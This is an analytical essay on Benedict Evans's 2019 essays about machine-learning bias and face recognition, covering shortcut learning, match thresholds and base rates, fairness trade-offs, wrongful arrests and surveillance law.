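# Benedict Evans's 2019 essays on AI bias and face recognition

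## The two essays and the technology they discuss

Benedict Evans is a technology analyst who writes essays and a weekly newsletter about how new technologies spread and what they change. In 2019 he published two essays on problems with artificial intelligence that were becoming subjects of public debate. In *Notes on AI Bias*, dated 15 April, he explains how software that finds patterns in data can find the wrong ones. In *Face recognition and AI ethics*, from September, he discusses which uses of face recognition software people will accept and who should set the limits.

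When he wrote the essays, Evans worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young technology companies and profits if they grow. He had announced the move in January 2014, fifteen years after starting out as a junior analyst, and promised to keep analysing the industry in public. In a radio interview published as *Transcript* (2018), Barry Ritholtz introduced him as a partner who worked there as an analyst. By his own later account (2026), Evans stayed until 2019. His employer therefore had money in the industry that both essays discuss, though neither essay promotes a product.

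The September essay was originally headed "Face recognition, bad people and bad data" and opened with three summary points that no longer appear on Evans's own page. A copy from 11 September, *Face Recognition, Bad People and Bad Data* (2019), preserves the heading and the summary points. The investor Matt Clifford soon called the essay "for now, the definitive take" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. At the time, American scholars wanted a moratorium on face recognition, and British courts were already ruling on its use by the police.

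### How a model learns from examples

Evans explains the technology in both essays through the problem of writing a program that can tell whether a photo has a cat in it. Until about 2013, he writes, a programmer would have broken the job into logical steps, such as finding edges, detecting eyes, analysing the texture of fur and counting legs. The result was hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules that never really worked. Evans compares this to building a mechanical horse, which is possible in theory but too complicated in practice. People recognise cats without effort but can't explain how they do it.

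Machine learning avoids the difficulty by dropping the rules. Instead, programmers collect examples, called training data, say a hundred thousand photos of X and a hundred thousand of not-X, and have a computer derive a statistical model that separates the two sets. Given a new photo, the model returns a score for how well the photo fits X.

Photos collected to show one kind of object always contain other things too. Most photos of sheep also contain a grassy hill, and the grass takes up far more of the picture than the sheep do. Evans reports that image recognition systems therefore tend to label an empty green hillside "sheep". He uses "AI bias" to mean that a system has picked up a pattern its makers did not intend or do not want it to use, whether or not people are involved.

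His more serious case is a project to detect skin cancer in photographs. Dermatologists often put a ruler beside a suspicious lesion to show its size, and the example photos of healthy skin had no rulers. A large, sharp-edged ruler stands out more than the small blotch of an early cancer. In April, Evans wrote that the system was "sometimes" detecting rulers instead of cancer. In September, he described an extreme version in which every cancer photo has a ruler, no other photo does, and the builder ends up with a "ruler-recogniser".

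Evans names no project, but his description fits one at Stanford. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist there, told The Daily Beast that the team had trained a system on 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions and found that it performed as well as board-certified dermatologists. But the dermatologists had used a ruler only when a lesion worried them, so the system was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This problem is milder than if the system had simply been recognising rulers, because it could still have been picking up a good deal about the skin.

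The error also looks harder to catch in Novoa's version than in Evans's. Evans says the ruler has "no diagnostic value", but within that collection it was a useful clue, because its presence meant a doctor had been suspicious. The model would therefore have scored well by using it in a test on more photos from the same source. The shortcut fails when somebody lays a ruler next to a harmless mole, or photographs a dangerous one at home without a ruler. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, make the general point that such shortcuts in skin-lesion classifiers stay hidden in tests on data like the training data, and show up as gaps in performance when the clinic, the device or the patients' skin tone changes.

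Researchers have kept finding the same fault. An October 2019 medical review, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cites the ruler case and a similar one in which surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised a model's melanoma scores and its rate of false alarms. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) reports that ISIC 2019, a standard collection of 25,331 skin images, still contains both rulers and ink. Attia and Mukherjee also cite Bissoto and colleagues, who erased the lesions from the training images and found that the resulting classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

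In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately by pasting an artificial microscope lens into a growing share of the melanoma images, from none up to 90%, and training a separate model on each version. They then measured how much each of 18 features, including the lens, contributed to the model's final output. The lens's contribution rose from about zero to 43%. A model trained without the lens gave it almost no weight, even when tested on images that contained it. Evans is right about the mechanism, at least for this kind of error, because the model's reliance on the lens came from its training examples.

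Evans explains that the system only compares sets of numbers and doesn't understand what skin, cancer or a ruler is, any more than a washing machine understands what clothes are. If someone took all the healthy photos under one kind of light bulb and all the unhealthy ones under another, the difference in lighting might be enough to separate the two sets even if a person couldn't see it.

### From "probably" to "yes"

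Evans's account of X and not-X leaves out one step that face recognition needs. Developers train a single model on photos of many people, rather than a new model for each person the police are looking for. The model learns to turn any face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. The software then compares lists and produces a similarity score.

Software can use that score in two ways. In verification, it checks one face against one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. In identification, it searches for one face among many, such as a file of mugshots. Identification is much harder because it involves many more comparisons, and any of them could produce a match by coincidence. A system that scans 18,000 people in an afternoon and checks each against a list of 17,000 makes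 about 300 million comparisons.

Someone also has to set the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports two faces as the same person. Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers reported as matches but makes the system miss more of the people it should find. *Annex 16*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these systems, gives figures for one algorithm's false positive rate for white men. At a threshold of 3.358 on the algorithm's own scale, the rate was 3 in 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 2.987 raised the rate a thousandfold, to 3 in 10.

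The right setting depends on the job. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a threshold of zero stands for investigation: the software returns its nearest candidates, however poor, and a person goes through them. A threshold above zero is for cases where only strong matches should come back. Evans is describing a confusion between these two jobs when he complains about "publicity stunts" in which campaigners ran a politician's photo against a database of criminals at a low confidence level and announced a match. You could do the same with photos of cabbages, he writes, and the software would find you the closest cabbage. (He says that the campaigners trained the system on mugshots. More likely the mugshots were the file it searched, which is a different thing from training data.)

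Evans grants that the stunts still proved something. People are used to computers that give definite answers, such as whether a credit card is valid. Machine learning gives "maybe" and "probably", and if the designer of the screen turns "probably" into "yes", the person reading it has no reason to hesitate. Evans expects small vendors to sell such products to small police departments and assure them that AI can't be wrong. He adds that a dog is much better than a person at finding drugs, but that no court would convict on the dog's evidence.

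Evans writes that these systems give probabilities, but a similarity score is not the probability that the person on camera is the wanted one. That probability depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which the software cannot measure.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a camera scans 50,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. The system detects 90% of wanted people and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else.

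The system will then raise 9 correct alerts. The other 49,990 people will set off about 50 false ones, so roughly 15% of the 59 alerts will be right. A police officer who trusts a match will be wrong about six times out of seven, even though the system correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people.

Changing one figure at a time shows where the problem lies.

| Invented case (50,000 faces) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
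|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wanted, 90% detected, 0.1% falsely matched | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Detection rises to 99.85% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| False matches fall to 0.01% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 1,000 wanted people in the crowd | 900 | 49 | 95% |

ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the detection rate in the second row as the Japanese company NEC's result in NIST's tests, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That detection rate barely helps, but fewer false matches help a great deal. An operator who gets fewer false matches by raising the threshold will also miss some wanted people, which the third row ignores. The software is the same in the first and last rows, and only the crowd differs.

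Early police trials looked much like the first row. In 2020 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, used live face recognition at Oxford Circus, with cameras checking people's faces against a list as they walked past. The system scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, one of them correct, according to the news report *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. The seven false alerts were about 0.08% of the faces scanned.

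The rate of false alerts has since fallen a long way. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, gives a figure of 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. That is about one in 250,000. The invented system would have produced 3,000 false alerts from three million faces. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), covers four deployments on 6 and 8 January 2026, with the threshold at 0.64 and a list of about 16,800 people. The system scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none of them false. The log can't show how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert, so it covers only one of the two kinds of error.

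A low false match rate still doesn't guarantee that an alert is likely to be correct. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was wrong, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One error in 330,000 faces is as good as the Metropolitan Police's figure, even though 100% of the alerts were wrong.

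### Databases, and two kinds of harm

Evans thinks most of this has happened before. In the 1970s and early 1980s the computer industry produced the relational database, which keeps records in linked tables so a clerk can quickly pull together all the records on one person. Governments and companies had always been able to do that on a small scale, but databases let them do it to everyone. People "wrote books about it, a lot", as Evans puts it, and then databases became so ordinary that hardly anyone notices them. He expects the same to happen with machine learning.

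Evans sorts the old failures by cause. The data may be wrong, as when the tax office misspells a name. The software may rest on a bad assumption. A security researcher claimed to have registered the licence plate "NULL", a word programmers use for an empty field, and received hundreds of strangers' parking tickets. The people using the computer may lack the training to see that it is wrong or the authority to act. All three causes also apply to a false match on a police officer's screen.

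The comparison is weaker on one point, which Evans raises in his April essay. A clerk who looks up a misspelled name can see the error, but nobody can open a skin cancer model and find a line about rulers, because the pattern is spread over thousands or more numerical settings. He thinks people overstate this difference, because large organisations are hard to audit too.

Evans also takes from the database years the distinction that organises his thinking in both essays. People worried about what would happen if the systems didn't work, and also about what would happen if they did. The April essay is nearly all about failure. The September essay gives each worry its own part, and Evans calls accurate systems in the wrong hands an "equal and opposite problem", citing China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as the usual example. The two problems also need different remedies. Better training data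 and a stricter threshold would spare innocent people from false alerts, but wouldn't help a dissident whom the camera identifies correctly.

Evans's labels for the two halves, "When good people use bad data" and "When bad people use good data", are simpler than the material they cover. In April he had already described insurers whose data correctly shows that women are safer drivers, in places where the law forbids using this to set prices. He counts this as a bias problem even though the system works. Much of the September essay's second half is about banks that recognise their customers and transit authorities that count journeys, where the data may be fine and nobody is obviously bad.

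## Is bias a fault of data and process?

Evans ends his April essay by rejecting two slogans. People who say "AI is maths, so it cannot be biased" are wrong, he writes, and so are people who call machine learning "inherently biased". His argument runs in four steps:

1. A model finds statistical patterns in its examples without understanding what the examples show.
2. The patterns depend on the data, and people choose the data.
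3. People also decide what to do with the model's output.
4. So machine learning is neither neutral nor biased by nature. Bias depends on the data and on what people do with it.

### Examples and remedies

Evans uses the skin cancer detector to show three ways data can mislead. The photos may include too few people with some skin tones, so the system makes more mistakes on them. They may contain a visible but irrelevant object, such as the dermatologists' ruler. Or they may differ in a way no human can see, for instance because Apple or Google changed a phone's noise reduction between the photos of healthy skin and those of unhealthy skin. Evans thinks the first fault is in one respect the easiest to deal with, because people already know that data may be skewed between human groups and can plan to check for it, whereas nobody plans to check for a camera update.

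Evans's turbine example doesn't involve people. A manufacturer trains a model on sensor readings from a thousand turbines that were about to fail and a thousand that were working. By coincidence, 75% of the failing turbines have Siemens sensors, compared with 12% of the working ones, so the model learns to detect Siemens sensors.

Evans's real example is Amazon, which built a system to screen CVs using its own successful hires as examples, most of whom were men. The system favoured men even when a CV didn't state the applicant's gender. Evans suggests that vocabulary or school sports acted as proxies, indirectly revealing gender. He adds that Amazon noticed and never put the system into production. Edwards (2020) reports in *The quest to make AI less prejudiced* that Amazon dropped the project in 2017 because executives no longer trusted that the tool would not discriminate in other ways.

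Where car insurers are not allowed to charge women less for driving more safely, an insurer could delete first names from its records, but other details might still act as proxies for gender. Evans imagines the company discovering this only when the regulator analyses its quotes and fines it. To check for itself, the insurer would need to know each customer's gender, which is the information it had tried to remove.

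Evans calls all of these bias, but they need different treatment. Data from a wider mix of turbines would fix the Siemens problem, because the sensor has nothing to do with failure, but more driving records wouldn't fix the insurance problem, because the correlation is real and the objection is to using it. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025) takes a useful distinction from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 work on computer systems. Statisticians use "bias" without moral judgement to mean a mismatch between a sample and a population, while "bias of moral import" means unfair discrimination.

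Evans groups the remedies into three kinds: rigour in collecting and managing training data, technical tools for diagnosing what a model does, and training, education and caution when companies put models into products. He thinks harm is most likely to come from a "third tier" contractor who assembles a system from open-source parts it doesn't really understand. The contractor sells it to a buyer who sees "AI" on the label, doesn't ask the right questions, and tells minimum-wage staff to do whatever the system says. Evans considers this a "human" problem, not particularly an AI one.

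Experimental evidence supports putting data first. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes a field experiment in which about 400 AI engineers, randomly assigned to different conditions, built algorithms to predict people's performance in maths. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code.

However, Xiang (2024) calls collecting large, representative datasets in practice an unsolved problem. One of her examples is StreetBump, an app that detected potholes for the city of Boston from the movements of drivers' phones. It under-reported potholes in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones. Companies can also collect data badly. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange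 for $5 gift cards.

### Accurate data, wrong target

Evans attributes the Amazon result to a skewed set of examples, which suggests that Amazon needed more women's CVs. Edwards points out that, as far as anyone knows, the problem wasn't a lack of women in the data. Amazon had hired women at lower rates, and the model learned to copy that because its makers had asked it to find people like those Amazon had picked before.

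The same prejudiced history could have given a different result if the algorithm had been trained to predict something else. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models a case in which managers discriminate against African American applicants. Those who are hired have had to meet a higher standard, so on average they do well in the job. An algorithm trained to predict the performance of past hires would then recommend more African American applicants than if the managers had been fair. This result is theoretical, and I expect it would fail if the same managers also wrote the performance reviews.

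Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the problem in American health care a month after Evans's second essay. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examines a commercial system for finding patients who need extra help, of a kind that health companies applied to millions of people. Its makers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them. Edwards puts the gap at about $1,800 a year for a patient with a chronic condition. Black patients were also considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

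The result would have been the same even if the cost records had been complete and correct, so Evans's first remedy wouldn't have caught the fault. His second might have, but only if somebody had compared the scores with how ill the patients were. The case also doesn't fit his prediction about weak contractors, since the researchers describe the algorithm as typical of its industry.

### Choices inside the model

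Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, defended a blunter version of the data view in June 2020. An image-sharpening tool had turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a white man, and LeCun replied that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that blaming the data places too little responsibility on model designers. Real data is always messy, and nobody can list in advance every feature that might cause problems, so designers should also look at their own choices. Her examples include how long they train a model and whether they use differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's record. Both can change how accurate the model is for groups with few examples.

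Stinson gives an example of bias that doesn't depend on biased data. The k-means algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance from the points to their cluster centres. Suppose the data contains a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and the designer asks for two clusters. Both centres can land inside the large group, because shortening many small distances reduces the total more than shortening a few long ones. The algorithm then treats the small group as outliers. Ghadiri and colleagues fixed this by changing the quantity that the algorithm minimises, not the data.

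Evans had seen part of this in April, when he wrote that a skin cancer system might be 98% accurate for one group and 91% for another "not perhaps because of bias in the sample", but because darker skin might need a model with a different structure. Nathanael Fast picked out that passage two weeks later in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *AI and the Nature of Bias* (2019). He argued that the builders had defined the problem too broadly by treating cancer detection on all skin as one task. Evans's passage is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that what a model finds "depends on the data".

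Other choices have no neutral option. Suppose a model flags people likely to default on a loan in two groups of 1,000. Half of the first group will default, but only a fifth of the second. In both groups, the model flags 80% of future defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. These equal error rates seem fair, but 80% of the people flagged in the first group will default, compared with 50% in the second.

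| Invented case (1,000 people per group) | Future defaulters | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Second group | 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Second group, false alarms cut to 5% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Flags are now less reliable in the second group. The lender can make them equally reliable by cutting false alarms there to 5%, but then a borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model can't have the same detection rate, false alarm rate and flag reliability in both. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this result in 2016. The essay *Algorithmic Bias* (2018), on the blog Modern Descartes, says that each rule in a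 similar set of fairness rules has people who think it is the "obvious" choice. More representative data doesn't settle which rule to use.

### Does "process" cover everything?

Evans could easily reply that all of these objections concern process, since people chose cost as the target, decided how long to train the model, and will have to pick a fairness rule. But that reply would work for any case of bias, so the claim that bias is a fault of data and process would no longer help anyone find the cause.

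Stinson separates two questions that Evans treats as one: where in a system the bias sits, and who is responsible for it. Bias can enter when people select the problem, collect data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it. Calling bias "a human problem" identifies who is responsible, but not where in the system the bias sits.

The difference matters in Stinson's account of the 2020 A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. After the pandemic cancelled the exams, officials used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. If a school had never produced an A*, the top grade, the model couldn't predict one for any pupil there. Private school pupils gained on average, while those at state schools in poor areas lost. Stinson argues that the exam records were complete and probably less biased than teachers' grades, so cleaning the data would not have helped. She puts the fault in how tightly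 the model tied each pupil's grade to the school's past results.

Evans's claim rules out the idea that machine learning discriminates whatever anyone does with it. It is weaker as a guide to repairs, because his three remedies don't address whether the model is predicting the right thing. Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems* goes further and questions whether the fault in Amazon's tool lies in any one place, since it could lie in the data, the decision to build the tool or the position of women in the industry. That may be true of the causes, but Amazon still had to decide what to change first, and it chose to scrap the tool.

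### Face recognition and the police

The "publicity stunts" that Evans complains about in September are probably two tests by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), though he doesn't name them. In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. In August 2019 its California branch did the same with 120 state legislators and got 26. Amazon objected that the first test used a match threshold of 80%, and said police should use 99%.

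Evans takes much the same view of the threshold, but 80% was Amazon's own default. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold at all. Evans's joke about matching politicians to cabbages also leaves out that people of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

Twenty-eight matches are too few to prove much. In December 2019 NIST published far better evidence, from tests of 189 algorithms. When comparing one face with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although NIST didn't test the cause. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false matches.

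Better data fixed part of the problem. After Joy Buolamwini's research on face analysis software showed much higher error rates for darker-skinned women, IBM built a new dataset that drew on Bollywood films, and Prospect reports that models given better data do better on darker faces. But the gap remains in systems that police use. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the national police database. At a low threshold, it wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision after forces complained of fewer leads. This supports Evans in that people knew about the problem and chose the setting, but because of how the software performed, their choice put some groups at far greater risk of a false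 match than others.

False face recognition matches have led to wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 over a shoplifting he had nothing to do with. As of June 2026, there had been more than a dozen such arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that in July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months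 in jail* (2026).

The most useful case for testing Evans's argument is that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the police department's own policy already allowed officers to use face recognition matches as leads but not to establish identity. The detective denies wrongdoing.

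A more accurate system might have prevented any of these false matches, but checking where the person was at the time would have prevented the arrest even with bad software. This supports Evans's emphasis on the user. But he expected untrained people to believe the machine because nobody had told them it could be wrong, and in Kentucky, if the complaint is right, the department's rules included that warning. Inaccurate software and careless police work also make each other's effects worse. When officers skip the check, a group that gets ten times as many false matches can expect roughly ten times as many wrongful arrests from the same number of searches.

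### Auditing models and organisations

Evans also answers people who fear that nobody will be able to tell when a model is biased. He replies that researchers were already building tools to find out which features matter most to a model, and that what was impractical in 2019 might soon be practical. He also argues that organisations are no easier to audit. People inside NASA had information suggesting that the space shuttle Columbia was in danger, but the organisation as a whole failed to act on it, even though it had gone through a full investigation after losing Challenger.

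The first reply has turned out partly right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that translates a language model's internal activity into text. One model writes a description of the activity, a second reconstructs the activity from the description alone, and the researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context, the sort of hidden inference that worried Amazon's executives. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies by other methods.

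Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the inner workings of models in full. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including better ways to monitor a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful and argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. A simpler method is to read the reasoning a model writes out, but Lindsey notes that this gives auditors less to read as newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

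But an auditor can answer many questions about bias without looking inside the system. Obermeyer's team compared risk scores with patients' health, NIST counted false matches, and Evans's imaginary regulator analysed insurance quotes. An auditor using these methods needs the results and some record of each person's group.

They also complicate his comparison with organisations. A court can question a detective under oath about why he made an arrest, but it can't question a model that way. A company, however, can run its CV screener twice on the same application, changing only the name of a school sport, and see whether the score differs. It can't test a manager as cleanly, because the manager will remember the first CV.

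## Where is face recognition acceptable?

A face recognition system that never made a mistake would end arrests over false matches, but people would still disagree about where to use it. Evans turns to this problem in the second half of his September essay. He lists the questions people commonly ask about a particular use:

- Is the state doing it, or a private company?
- Is it active, so that you knowingly take part, or passive, so that it happens as you walk past?
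- If it is passive, does anyone tell you? If it is active, can you refuse?
- Does the system link your face to your name, or only to an anonymous number?
- Do you benefit, or only somebody else?
- Where does the operator keep the data, who can see it, and can you have it deleted?

He offers these as a description of how people already think, and doesn't say which question should win when the answers conflict.

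### Clear cases and unclear ones

At passport control, a machine compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport and another on file. Evans thinks most people are comfortable with that, and perhaps with their bank doing something similar, because they know it is happening and can see why. At the other extreme, he imagines a property developer whose cameras follow everyone down a shopping street, record which products they pick up and try on, and link this to their credit cards. The shoppers may not know about it and get nothing from it.

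These cases are easy because most of the answers support the same conclusion, so we can't tell from them which questions matter most. The right to refuse can't be decisive, because travellers have to let somebody check their face to cross a border, and few people object.

Evans then changes the details. The developer might drop the names and only count visitors, or follow people by their clothes and gait. A transit authority might use anonymised faces to study typical journeys. He asks how this differs from what shops already do with credit cards, and leaves the question open.

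Whether shoppers stay anonymous depends on what the system stores. People can replace a card but not a face, so if the developer keeps the list of numbers that the software derived from a shopper's face, anyone who later gets a named photo of that shopper could work out whose movements the "anonymous" record describes. If the system deletes those lists every night and keeps only totals, it works much more like a turnstile.

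A law about faces wouldn't cover gait recognition. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, told the government that rules for law enforcement should be "technology-neutral" and cover any tool that identifies, matches or monitors people.

The police cases are harder. Evans writes that people accept "Wanted" posters and that number plate cameras are already common. But he isn't sure people would agree about a patrol car that scanned every face within a hundred yards against a national list of outstanding warrants, even if the police were looking only for real criminals. People might also object to constant scanning of everyone, yet accept a search of old footage for one person. The patrol car example is no longer far-fetched. *Real-Time Facial Recognition* (Campbell, Behrman and colleagues, 2026) discusses the technology's spread to police body cameras.

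| Case | Operator | Do people knowingly take part? | Linked to a name? | Who benefits? | Reaction Evans expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport control | State | Yes | Yes | Traveller and state | Comfort |
| Developer tracks shoppers | Company | No | Yes | Company | Discomfort |
| Same tracking without names | Company | No | No | Company | Unclear |
| Patrol car scans every face | State | No | If there is a match | The public | No consensus |
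| Police search old footage for one face | State | No | If there is a match | The public | Perhaps acceptance |

The last two cases get the same answers. Evans notices that they feel different and asks, "What's the repeatable chain of logic?" His list can't provide one, because it doesn't cover how many people the police check or whether they had a reason to check them.

### Why scale might matter

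In 2019 Evans suspected that people dislike automation itself. His example is the US firearms agency, whose staff have to look through gun records by hand because the law forbids the agency from keeping them in a searchable database. He wondered whether people object to some kinds of surveillance altogether or only to making them too easy.

Evans was more definite by 2024, when he wrote in *AI and problems of scale* that "a change in scale can itself be a change in principle". He retells a 1930s detective story in which Inspector Maigret asks the telephone exchange to hold a call until he can get there by taxi and listen in. People accept the police listening to one call with a warrant, but not to every call all the time, even though you could say that only the scale differs.

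Evans supports this with an example from the music industry. People once said that the file-sharing service Napster was no different from mix tapes, but recorded music revenue then fell by more than half between 2000 and 2014. This shows that scale can change a practice's consequences. To show that scale also changes the principle, Evans would need to say what people lose under mass surveillance but not under individual surveillance.

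Judges tried to say exactly that in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012), which Evans cites in both essays. Police suspected a nightclub owner of dealing drugs and got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's car. The warrant required them to install it within ten days in the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and followed the car for 28 days.

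Evans wrote in 2024 that the court held the police need a warrant to use a tracker but not to follow someone in person. He is roughly right about following someone in person, but the court didn't go as far as requiring a warrant for a tracker. It held that attaching the tracker and using it to monitor the car was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It didn't decide whether such a search could be reasonable without a valid warrant, because the government had failed to raise that argument in the lower court. The majority also relied on the officers' physical intrusion on private property, which a camera across the street doesn't involve.

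Two separate opinions give the reasons relevant to cameras. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy" were practical. Following a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Justice Sotomayor added that a long record of someone's movements reveals their politics, religion and sex life, and that people who think the state may be watching become less willing to speak and associate freely.

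These reasons separate cases that Evans doesn't distinguish. A patrol car that scans faces and immediately deletes the scans of everyone who doesn't match removes the old limit on police effort, but it doesn't build a record of anyone's life. A network of cameras that stores every sighting removes the same limit and also builds that record, so it is worse on these grounds even if both systems scan the same number of people.

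The majority objected that nobody could say where to draw the line. If four weeks is too long for a drug case, it asked, what about two days for stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist? Alito gave no exact limit and thought legislatures were better placed to set one.

The court took up his reasoning in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States* (FindLaw). The FBI had obtained 12,898 location points from a robbery suspect's phone, covering 127 days. The court held, five to four, that this was a search, partly because such records are "effortlessly compiled" and let the police trace a person's past movements. The majority said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

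In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of phone location data counts as a search. Police had asked Google which phones were near a robbed credit union, and narrowed 19 users down to three. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision a modest extension of *Carpenter*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the ruling may affect other warrants that look for an unknown suspect in a large database.

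The phone cases cast some doubt on Evans's contrast between live scanning and old footage. Even a search for one face depends on cameras having already recorded everyone, and the police can choose whom to look for afterwards. If the footage covers a whole city for a year, they could reconstruct what almost anyone did in public. Neither ruling settles how the law should treat such searches, since people also carry phones into homes and clinics, where there are no street cameras.

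### Can analysis give an answer?

Evans thinks some discomfort with face recognition is only a reaction to novelty. He describes four conclusions people may reach about a practice. They may decide that it is new and bad, or that it is new and they don't care. They may see it as a new version of something old that never worried them. Or they may decide that it has happened before, but that using faces makes it different or just makes them notice it.

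Evans expects countries to reach different answers on face recognition, as they have on identity cards. He writes that the French don't worry about their cards, which he wrongly treats as compulsory, but that their census doesn't record ethnicity because the Nazis used such information to round up Jews. Germany also has cards, despite strong objections to other kinds of state intrusion. Evans writes that Britain has always refused them, but it had compulsory cards from 1939 to 1952. Liberty, a civil liberties group, has since criticised the British government for announcing digital ID legislation in a King's Speech before finishing its public consultation. So attitudes vary over time as well as between countries.

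Evans concludes that there is "not necessarily any right answer here" and no way to reach one through "any analytic process". His best evidence is that the United States bans a searchable gun database, yet a company called PatronScan checks driving licences there against a private blacklist of 38,000 people, shared by more than 600 bars and nightclubs. He says nobody in 1980 could have predicted that with a decision matrix.

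That is good evidence that people can't use analysis to predict what a society will choose, but they may still be able to use it to criticise the choice. For example, someone could compare the gun database with the bar blacklist and argue that the law is wrong about one of them.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) had already proposed a method for this kind of criticism. She argues that each social setting has its own norms about what information people may collect and where it may go, and that breaking those norms violates privacy. *Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, lists five things to check: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is sent.

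This is close to Evans's remark that "different entities have permission for different things". His phone company knows where he is and his bank knows how much money he has, but he wouldn't want either to have the other's information. Nissenbaum's method is also more useful than Evans's own list for judging his police cases, and the same reasoning could be applied to other cases. Police normally need some reason before they check a particular person's identity. With the patrol car, they check everyone first and look for a reason afterwards, which changes the terms on which they get the information. Searching old footage for a named robbery suspect mostly keeps to the old terms, provided the police can't search for anyone they like.

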